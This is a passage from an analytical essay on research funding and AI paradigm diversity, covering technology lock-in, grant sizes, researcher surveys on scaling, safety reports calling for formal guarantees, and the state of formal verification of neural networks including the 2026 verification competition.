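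Light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power mainly because the US Navy chose light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, light water was far ahead. By the time the other designs were ready, it was too well established for them to catch up. This is the lock-in that Arthur's model predicts, and Klinger and colleagues cite the case as a warning for AI.

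The parallel between nuclear reactors and AI is fairly close at first. The video game market funded the chips that later suited neural networks, much as submarine programs funded the reactor design that later supplied cities with power. The parallel then weakens because rival designs are easier to test in AI. A reactor takes years and a lot of money to build, so engineers get few chances to learn from a rival design, while AI researchers can train a small version of a rival system in a day and publish the result. If the rival works only at a very large scale, however, they face a problem similar to the reactor builders'.

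The case also doesn't prove that the market settled on a worse reactor. Nobody spent as much on improving the other designs as on light water, so the claim that they were better rests on engineers' judgement of what they might have become. Liebowitz and Margolis could ask why no utility or government profited from knowing that another design was better. Canada did develop heavy-water reactors and Britain gas-cooled ones, but neither design displaced light water elsewhere.

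Federal policy did more than private companies to produce this concentration. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) attributes the direction of the technology to that policy. The Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, about 40% of its research money went to power reactors. If that share was steady, reactors received about 8% of federal research spending at first and 4% later. The government also limited companies' liability for accidents, a subsidy that may have been worth at least as much as the commission's research on civilian reactors.

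An early customer with demanding requirements can help a design more than a research grant can, so a government might support verifiable AI by buying verified systems for railway signals or medical devices. But the Navy was such a customer too, and it needed a reactor that suited submarines. A government that buys one kind of verifiable AI too early could make it hard for a better kind to compete.

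### A few large grants or many small ones?

Funders can also concentrate money on a small number of scientists. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely for their review, *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020). Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that as grants get larger, results grow more slowly than the funding or stop growing.

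*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) looked at Canadian researchers in three disciplines. Those with more money had somewhat more impact but less impact per dollar, and researchers whose funding increased did not reliably do better afterwards. Such comparisons can overstate the effect of large grants, because successful scientists attract more money, or understate it, because those scientists may also take on harder projects that produce fewer papers.

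Aagaard and colleagues also discuss reasons to concentrate funding. A group may need a minimum number of people to work well, expensive equipment is wasted if nobody can afford to run it, and talented scientists may make better use of additional money. Some studies find that larger grants are beneficial up to a certain size.

Whether dividing a grant produces more results depends on the minimum cost of the project. Suppose a group's results grow with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money produces twice the results. Dividing a $4 million grant equally among four groups then doubles the total results. But if the project requires training a neural network, and the training costs $2 million, four groups with $1 million each will produce nothing, so the single large grant is better.

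In verifiable AI, developing a new proof method or a small logic solver may take only a few people, so a funder can reasonably support many groups. But testing a method on a large modern network requires more computing power than a small grant can buy. The funder could pay for one shared computing facility and divide the rest of the money among many groups.

The number of grants is a poor measure of the variety of methods. A hundred small grants could all go to people who train neural networks, while one large grant could pay for a verifiable design that nobody else is working on. The evidence on grant size therefore does little to show whether AI has too few approaches.

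### What it costs to change direction

A funder that wants more work on a topic has to persuade people to leave another one or train new people. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to persuade scientists to switch. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for applications on a particular subject, and Myers compared these subjects with scientists' previous work. Scientists are less likely to apply if the subject is far from their own and more likely to apply if more money is available, so Myers could use their choices to estimate how much money makes up for a given distance.

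Getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes a lot of money. But Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Getting academics in AI to change fields probably costs a similar amount, though competition from companies could push it higher. Lu and colleagues' figures on moves into AI show that computer scientists do change fields when the attraction is strong enough. A public funder can rarely match companies' salaries or computing power, so it will usually do better to start with researchers whose work is already close to the topic. Suppose a software verification specialist needs $300,000 to take up neural networks, while an expert on language models wants $600,000 to take up verification. The same budget would then move twice as many verification specialists as language model experts. A programme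 such as ARIA's, which brings mathematicians and computer scientists together around one goal, can also attract researchers from neighbouring fields.

Researchers who move to a new research area often produce less successful work at first. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals an author cited with those the author had cited in the previous three years. Of the papers closest to an author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with only 2.2% of those furthest away. The penalty for moving has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field.

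Scientists who are already struggling might be more likely to change subject, which would make the penalty look larger than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers didn't choose, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew people from many fields into work on the virus. Those who had moved further from their earlier work still did worse.

This can be consistent with the success of the highly cited newcomers who arrived after a star's death, because they chose when to enter the subject and brought ideas that suited it. Azoulay and colleagues also counted how many highly cited papers outsiders added, not how often an outsider's paper succeeded, so outsiders could have failed more often than insiders and still produced some of a subject's best work.

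The penalty may be smaller in AI because its methods are general. Someone who moves from images to language can keep using neural networks. Moving from neural networks to formal proof involves different mathematics and software, so it probably resembles the longer moves in the study. A funder who judges researchers making this move by their citations after two or three years would probably stop funding them too soon.

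### Patient grants and lotteries

The clearest evidence for patient funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. In the 1990s it funded scientists for five years at a time, expected to renew most of their funding and let them change their plans. When it didn't renew a scientist's funding, it phased the money out gradually. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was shorter, paid for a specific project and depended more on early results.

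In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those in the second group who most resembled the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier papers, and they moved further into new topics. One would expect both more successes and more failures if secure funding encourages people to take risks.

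The study was not an experiment. HHMI chooses scientists for their promise, and its selectors may have noticed something that publication records don't show. Its funding is also generous, so the effect could come partly from the amount of money rather than HHMI's patience. The study is still the best reason to think that a funder can change the kind of research scientists do.

AI researchers often need less patience than biologists, since many of their experiments take days. But a new verification method may take years to reach a useful size, and until then it will perform worse than a large neural network. Long grants like HHMI's would help most with that kind of work, but they wouldn't steer anyone towards it, because HHMI funds people and lets them choose their topics. A funder who gave ten AI researchers complete freedom might get ten better projects on language models. To get work on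 verification, it would have to select people who already wanted to do it.

Some funders have tried to help unusual projects by using lotteries, typically after rejecting weak applications. They do this because they think reviewers can recognise bad proposals but are poor at ranking good ones. Pier and colleagues (2018) tested this with 43 reviewers and 25 NIH applications in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually received funding, so reviewers may still be able to identify weak applications.

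Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% supported the lottery for these grants, but only 40% supported it for other kinds. Past winners were more favourable than losers. Most research on funding lotteries concerns their fairness, cost and acceptance, and there is little evidence that they lead to better or more original discoveries.

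A lottery also would not by itself change what people apply for. If 5% of the acceptable applications concern verifiable AI, about 5% of the winners will too. That would raise the topic's share if reviewers had been choosing 2%, but lower it if they had been choosing 8%. A funder who wants 30% would have to set money aside for the topic, and could then draw lots among the applications for it.

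## What AI researchers say in surveys and joint reports

Most AI researchers who answered surveys in 2022 and 2025 doubted that scaling would be enough. Many also expected symbolic methods to play a large part, but new kinds of neural network were at least as popular. Researchers who doubt scaling don't necessarily believe that verifiable designs would do better. Joint reports from 2025 recommend research on formal guarantees but concede that nobody can yet give strong ones for the leading systems.

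### The AAAI survey

In 2024, Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society covering all of AI, recruited 24 experienced researchers to study where AI research was heading. AAAI also surveyed its wider community for their report (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who replied, 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

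Respondents to one question rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the forecasts of company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. It also pointed out that such forecasts help justify huge spending on hardware.

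Academics also have interests that could bias the survey. AAAI's community includes people who work on logic, planning and other alternatives to scaling, and those who feel that the field overlooks their work may be keener to fill in a survey about its future. AAAI (2025) advised the US government that basic research funding should support many approaches, not only the most popular. Still, the bias would have to be large to reverse the result. If doubters were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 61%. Their share would fall below half only if they were more than three times as likely to reply.

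The question's wording is a bigger problem for the critics. AGI is a high bar, and a researcher can think that scaling won't reach it but still consider scaling the best method available. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, so he would presumably have answered "unlikely". But he rejects neurosymbolic hybrids and is developing a different kind of neural network.

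The 76% figure can't serve as the probability of failure in Acemoglu's model, in which an alternative is worth developing if the dominant design is likely enough to fail, because it is a share of people. The model also concerns a failure that makes people want the alternative, whereas a language model that never reaches general intelligence could still sell well for decades.

### What the respondents wanted instead

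AAAI's survey let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8% said that symbolic techniques would need to make up at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning, including 24.8% who said at least three quarters. The other 38.2% put the minimum share at a quarter or less.

This is probably the best survey evidence for the critics, but the respondents chose to take the survey and then chose to answer its questions on reasoning. Of those who answered these questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. The 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, a third of everyone who took the survey.

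The percentage is also ambiguous. AlphaProof may spend almost all its computing power on neural networks, but nobody could rely on its proofs without its symbolic checker, so two people who agree on how such a system works could answer 5% and 50%.

In the same group, 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important, and 76.9% said the same of combining learning with reasoning. Yet only 37.4% thought that a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, and 23.7% thought it needs a formal system and a solver. AAAI suggested that researchers should do more to publicise the successes of formal methods. That may be right, but people often reason without proofs, so someone can value proofs highly without making them part of the definition of reasoning.

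To make AI trustworthy, 77% of the survey's respondents rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, and 61% said the same of replacing neural networks with models that people can understand. For getting AI to state facts correctly, new neural architectures again came first, at 73%, with external fact-checking tools close behind at 70%. These answers suggest a good deal of support for adding checkers around a neural network and less for giving up neural networks, even among people who may doubt that scaling them will be enough.

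### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what percentage of active researchers in the field would agree.

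| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

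The gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. The statement was strong because it allowed for all the data and computing power that could exist this century. Respondents thought almost half of their colleagues accepted it, but few actually did.

Uncertainty may account for part of this. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and Michael and colleagues counted each as its midpoint, so someone who had no idea and picked the middle range counted as guessing 50%. If half the respondents did that and the other half correctly picked 0–20%, the average guess would be 30%, even though nobody had a mistaken belief about scaling. Four of the five guesses in the table lie between the real figure and 50%, which is consistent with this explanation.

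However, uncertainty can't explain the guesses about built-in structure. Half the respondents thought explicit representations of language structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. People who guessed 50% because they were unsure would have been almost exactly right, but the average guesses were at least 12 percentage points too low. So these researchers do seem to have underestimated how many colleagues shared their interest in alternatives.

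Only 327 respondents had published enough to count as active researchers, about 5% of all active researchers. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. If the other 95% of active researchers were keener on scaling, the guesses may have been closer to the truth than the survey result. But 47% would be the true figure only if people who believed in scaling were less than a quarter as likely to reply as everyone else, which seems unlikely.

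Respondents who thought the field focuses too much on scale were also more likely to think that private firms have too much influence. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between answers from different parts of the survey. Among academics, 82% thought firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Some respondents may therefore have criticized scaling mainly because they objected to the companies that can afford it.

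Half the respondents to this survey thought that most of the research on models that can explain themselves was going in the wrong direction, which makes the survey harder to use as support for verifiable AI. They may have wanted better research on the same subject, but their doubts about scaling clearly didn't make them confident in the existing alternatives.

### How a mistaken belief could narrow a field

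Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because reviewers seem unlikely to value it. Suppose a paper on a symbolic method needs the support of two of its three reviewers, and only reviewers who believe in scaling will oppose it. If 17% of reviewers believe in scaling, the paper has a 92% chance of acceptance, but an author who thinks 47% do will estimate the chance at 54%. If a paper that enlarges an existing model has a 70% chance, that author will write it instead, even though the symbolic paper was more likely to be accepted.

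The mistake can then sustain itself. New students see conferences full of papers on larger models and conclude that most researchers believe in scaling. Reviewers may reject unusual work because they think the community doesn't value it, even if they like it themselves. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers have become less confident, which would make this worse if unsure reviewers tend to follow what looks like the majority view.

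Unlike the economists' explanations, this one doesn't require anyone to profit from scaling. The problem would also be much easier to correct. A conference could tell a random half of its authors what their colleagues actually believe, then check whether those authors' next papers are more varied than the other half's.

A less hopeful explanation is that researchers may not know how to do the work they say they want. Michael and colleagues wondered why interdisciplinary work was so rare when 82% of respondents thought the field should make more use of other disciplines. They suggested that few people may know how to get useful results from it. The same could be true of symbolic methods. Learning that most colleagues also want a verifiable language system won't much help a researcher who doesn't know how to build one.

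### Have researchers' opinions changed?

Researchers' expectations can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked when machines would have a 50% chance of matching people at practically all tasks. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. ChatGPT came out between the two. The review also warns that answers vary substantially with the wording of such questions, and that optimists about AI may be overrepresented.

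In a 2025 survey, experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

AAAI published its survey in March 2025, so the 76% may no longer describe what researchers think. Changes in forecast dates can't show whether opinion has moved, because someone may expect powerful AI sooner thanks to a new design and still doubt scaling. AAAI would have to ask the same people the same question again. It should also say whether a neural network that works with a proof checker counts as a current approach. If it does, success in mathematics is evidence for scaling, and if it doesn't, that success partly supports the critics.

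### Formal guarantees in joint reports

Joint reports also call for more variety in AI research. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on discussions with AI researchers, though the opinions in it are its authors' own. Its lead author, David Jensen, thinks the current paradigm in every science seems final because researchers concentrate on exploiting it and overlook its weaknesses. The report's alternatives include neurosymbolic AI, but also quantum AI and AI with a physical body, so it supports variety in general rather than verifiable designs in particular. A robot that learns from its surroundings, for example, could be even harder to verify than a chatbot.

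The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is more specific. It lists priorities for research on AI safety and came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Among the priorities are three ways to build systems with guarantees:

- Researchers could extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into verified code. This would work only for some knowledge. A physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises faces in the way the physicist recognises their own mother.
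- They could build verifiable models of how an AI system affects its surroundings, based on probabilities or the laws of physics, and use them to reason about what an action would do.
- They could assemble a large system from small verified parts, starting with the hardware.

The *Singapore Consensus* compares the potential benefit to that of the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, where engineers can quantify the risk. But it acknowledges that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

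The word "consensus" is easy to read too much into. Formal guarantees are one of many priorities, along with monitoring systems during use and studying how networks work inside. Eight experts wrote the first draft, and the participants then commented on it. Three of the eight, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had also co-written the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that called mathematical guarantees promising, so it is unsurprising that the subject got its own section. The admission that these methods don't yet work for leading systems is more informative, because it came from people with good reason to be optimistic.

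*Science of Safe AI* (2025) is the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The participants were researchers whom the NSF had funded to make learning systems safe, most of them from control theory, robotics-related engineering or formal methods, and others who work on machine learning and language. According to the report, formal verification has serious trouble with large systems. It also often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as a formula. For example, engineers can state mathematically that a drone must not hit the ceiling, but not that a chatbot must avoid harm.

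The participants saw difficulties even where a proof is possible. Worst-case proofs need assumptions about the environment, and a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that it is less safe, like a car that brakes hard for every shadow. Probabilistic guarantees are more practical for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and may fail if conditions change. For language models, the workshop's report says that strong mathematical bounds are difficult to achieve in practice. It considers neurosymbolic programming a promising way to make systems easier to explain and verify, but this is still a hope for future research.

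The *Science of Safe AI* report also suggests that industry might neglect this work because companies find it hard to make money from safety, and it recommends that governments pay academics to study it. This fits the economic models in which firms ignore benefits they can't charge for. The people making the argument would receive some of the money, but the NSF had already found it convincing enough to start a programme in 2023, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners.

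## How far neural networks can be formally verified

Verification programs can prove facts about networks with millions of parameters, though usually only that a tiny change to the input doesn't change the answer. They have much more trouble with transformers, the design behind language models. Training a network to be easy to verify makes it much less accurate. More money would probably bring progress, but part of the obstacle is mathematical, and more computing power alone does little to overcome that part.

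### A proof small enough to check by hand

Take a network with a single input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. It has two units, and each applies ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose an engineer needs a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million values of x would reveal no exception, but the values in between would remain untested.

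The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a range that each number in the network must fall within. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because it adds the highest values of the two units even though x and −x can't both be 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, which proves the claim.

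Splitting works because a ReLU unit can only pass its input on or output zero. Once a verifier has fixed which of these each unit does, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative, and n undecided units can require up to 2^n cases. Thirty of them can produce more than a billion cases. Each network in a well-known set for avoiding aircraft collisions has 300 units, which could mean about 2 × 10^90 cases.

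### Splitting as late as possible

The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, avoids most of these cases by computing better bounds first. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, it encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

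αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels out and y is at most 1. The lines prove the claim without any splitting, because they preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x.

Straight-line bounds aren't always enough. Suppose a network subtracts two identical units, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), so that its output is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second limit the output to at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. If α is 0 or 1, this limit can reach 1. If α is 1/2, x cancels out and the limit is 0.5, the best that these lines can do. Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good values of α much as training searches for good weights. A limit of 0.5 is enough to prove that the output never exceeds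 0.6, but to prove that it never exceeds 0.4, the verifier has to split x at zero, which gives a limit of exactly 0 on each half.

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too weak, it splits one undecided unit into two cases and computes bounds for each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. The "beta" in the name refers to extra variables that build the splits into the lines, so a graphics chip can work on thousands of cases at once. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every split, but many proofs need few splits or none. In one of their tests, Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of a 21-layer image network using the lines alone.

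### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or for finding an input that breaks the property. It gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,000. All tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost.

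Thirteen tools competed on 24 benchmarks in the main track. Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
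| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The overall figure of 94% depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third come from the sentence classification benchmark, and without it the figure is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries the lines without any splitting, solved 46%, but several benchmarks leave out problems that basic methods can already solve.

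The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. The drone networks are tiny, but their problems cover whole regions of the drone's possible states. Only the top two tools solved more than nine of those 80 problems.

Verifiers can be wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The transformer benchmark excludes cases with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to reveal false proofs, and alpha-beta-CROWN's 123 proofs are the safer figure. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the network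 rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What the proofs cover

Most of the problems concern robustness. For the vision transformers, the verifier has to show that the label stays the same if every colour value in an image changes by at most 1/255 of the full range, which is too little to see. A proof covers only one image and the versions of it changed within that limit, so each new image needs its own proof. If nobody knows the right label for an image, the proof can show that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct.

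Some verification problems are much closer to what critics of scaling want. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the verifier proves limits on the networks' advice across whole ranges of those numbers. Other benchmarks test whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the grid's lines and generators, or whether a controller keeps a system safe from every state in a given region. Unlike a ban on harmful answers, these requirements involve only a few physical quantities, so engineers can write them as formulas.

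In one chatbot benchmark, networks have to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, or when a medical question calls for caution. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a two-layer network then classifies. The verifier takes a box of such lists, including those for many rewordings of the sentence, and tries to prove that every list in the box gets the right label. This claim was true for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and false for the other 662.

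A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces, so the 61% failure rate doesn't mean that rewording a question usually fools the classifier. More seriously, the proofs cover only the small classifier, so they give no guarantee for a rewording that the language model maps outside the box.

### Transformers

The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and correctly sort about 60% and 62% of their test images into ten classes. Their designers kept them small and replaced a standard component because full-sized transformers are very hard to verify. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer.

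Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the step that calculates how much each part of a text matters to the others. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a query and compares it with a key for every token it can attend to by multiplying their numbers together. An ordinary layer multiplies changing numbers only by fixed weights, but in attention the query and the key can both change, and no single straight line or flat surface fits their product well.

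*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to bound these products more tightly. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the first limit, even when the second was tighter. For example, if q is 0.9 and k is 0.2, the product is 0.18, but the first limit is 0.9 and the second is 0.2. The new method blends the two limits and searches for the best blend for each product, much as alpha-beta-CROWN searches for α.

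The newer method was tested on 1,400 problems in which one word of a film or business review changes slightly. For transformers with six layers, it could verify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. For TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, it could verify changes up to about 2.7 times as large. With a single layer, the two methods performed about equally. The tested models only judge whether a review is positive, a much narrower task than writing text.

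In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out this comparison. His bounds were tighter than CROWN's on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Halving the permitted change cuts their error to about a quarter. But he verified each head separately, and small errors in one head can grow as they pass through later layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such guarantees through the layers of small pretrained transformers. It replaces the usual test, which covers all tiny changes up to a fixed size, with sets built from actual paraphrases. This revealed differences between two heads that looked identical under the usual test.

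Memory also limits verification. A digit-reading network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its α values when alpha-beta-CROWN worked on 4,096 cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread the work over several graphics chips, using techniques that companies developed for training large models. In their test with two chips, dividing both the weights and the calculations nearly halved the memory used on each chip, but the method had to use interval bounds for some layers. In a six-layer network, the resulting bounds were off by as much as 792.

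Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With branch and bound, it saved almost no memory because the α values took up most of it. Dividing those too would be the next step and would let verifiers handle larger networks, but it wouldn't reduce the number of cases.

A more radical idea is to translate the transformer into a model that is easier to analyse, such as a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a text, multiplying and adding weights. Computer scientists have studied these automata for decades and have good methods for comparing them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton.

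The method needs a table with a row and a column for every possible text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion texts of three tokens, so a table covering them would have more than 10^28 entries. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real transformer, and they argue that any similar approach would face the same trade-off between accuracy and computing resources.

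Researchers can also prove the weaker claim that failures are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guaranteed limits on the probability of unsafe output, where earlier methods gave only estimates. In the simplest case, if 10,000 random tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. But at that rate, a model that answers a billion questions a day could still fail on 300,000 of them. The bound also may not hold for people who want harmful answers, because they don't choose their questions at random.

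### Networks built to be verified

Critics of scaling could reply that it makes little sense to leave verification until after a network is trained. Certified training makes the network easier to verify as it learns. For each training image, the program computes bounds on the network's output for all images within a small distance of it, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network gradually learns weights for which even rough bounds can rule out wrong answers.

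Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that use some of the best current methods. The proved accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which alpha-beta-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer:

| Images | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
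| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points when the guarantee covers changes of 2/255, and by almost 40 points when it covers changes of 8/255. Even a change of 8/255 is hard to notice in a photograph.

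The wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but its proved accuracy is almost six points lower. It may well be more robust too, but the verifier can't confirm this in time. If all the undecided images turned out to be safe, its proved accuracy would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. This is a small example of the conflict between scaling and verification, although on TinyImageNet the wider network's proved accuracy was slightly higher too.

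Another approach avoids searching through cases by limiting how strongly the network can react to its input. A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose the score for the right answer is 1 higher than for any other. If K is 10, changing the input by less than 0.05 can't alter the answer, because each score moves by less than 0.5.

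*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10^264, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The bound grows so large partly because the limits of successive layers multiply. For example, if each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the bound for all 12 together is 4,096. The network's real sensitivity may be far lower than the bound.

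Agarwal and colleagues think such limits are a poor fit for language. Attention often has to pick out one word and ignore the rest, and a tight bound prevents it from switching sharply, even though a single "not" should be able to reverse an answer.

Some designs make proofs easier. A two-level lattice network computes several linear formulas, takes the lowest result in each group of formulas, and outputs the highest of those. To prove that the output never exceeds 5, a verifier can check that no group's formulas are ever all above 5 at once. Each check is a standard linear problem, so the work grows with the number of groups instead of doubling with every unit. Five tools in the competition solved all 32 lattice problems, some on networks with tens of millions of parameters. But these networks have only two inputs and were generated at random, so the results don't show how much accuracy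 the design would lose on a real task.

Simple designs can also fail to help with verification. Binarised networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, mainly to save memory and energy. Two such networks in the competition recognise about 95% and 96% of German traffic signs. A third, the only one whose parameters are all binary, recognises 82%, though it also works with smaller images. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so those 36 were false and no verifier could have proved them.

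*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, discusses results showing that networks verifiable with interval bounds can approximate the same functions as other networks. In theory, then, an easily verified replacement should always be available, but building it probably takes an exponential amount of work. The accuracy that today's verifiable networks lose is therefore not inevitable, but nobody knows an efficient way to avoid losing it.

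### Lack of effort or mathematical difficulty?

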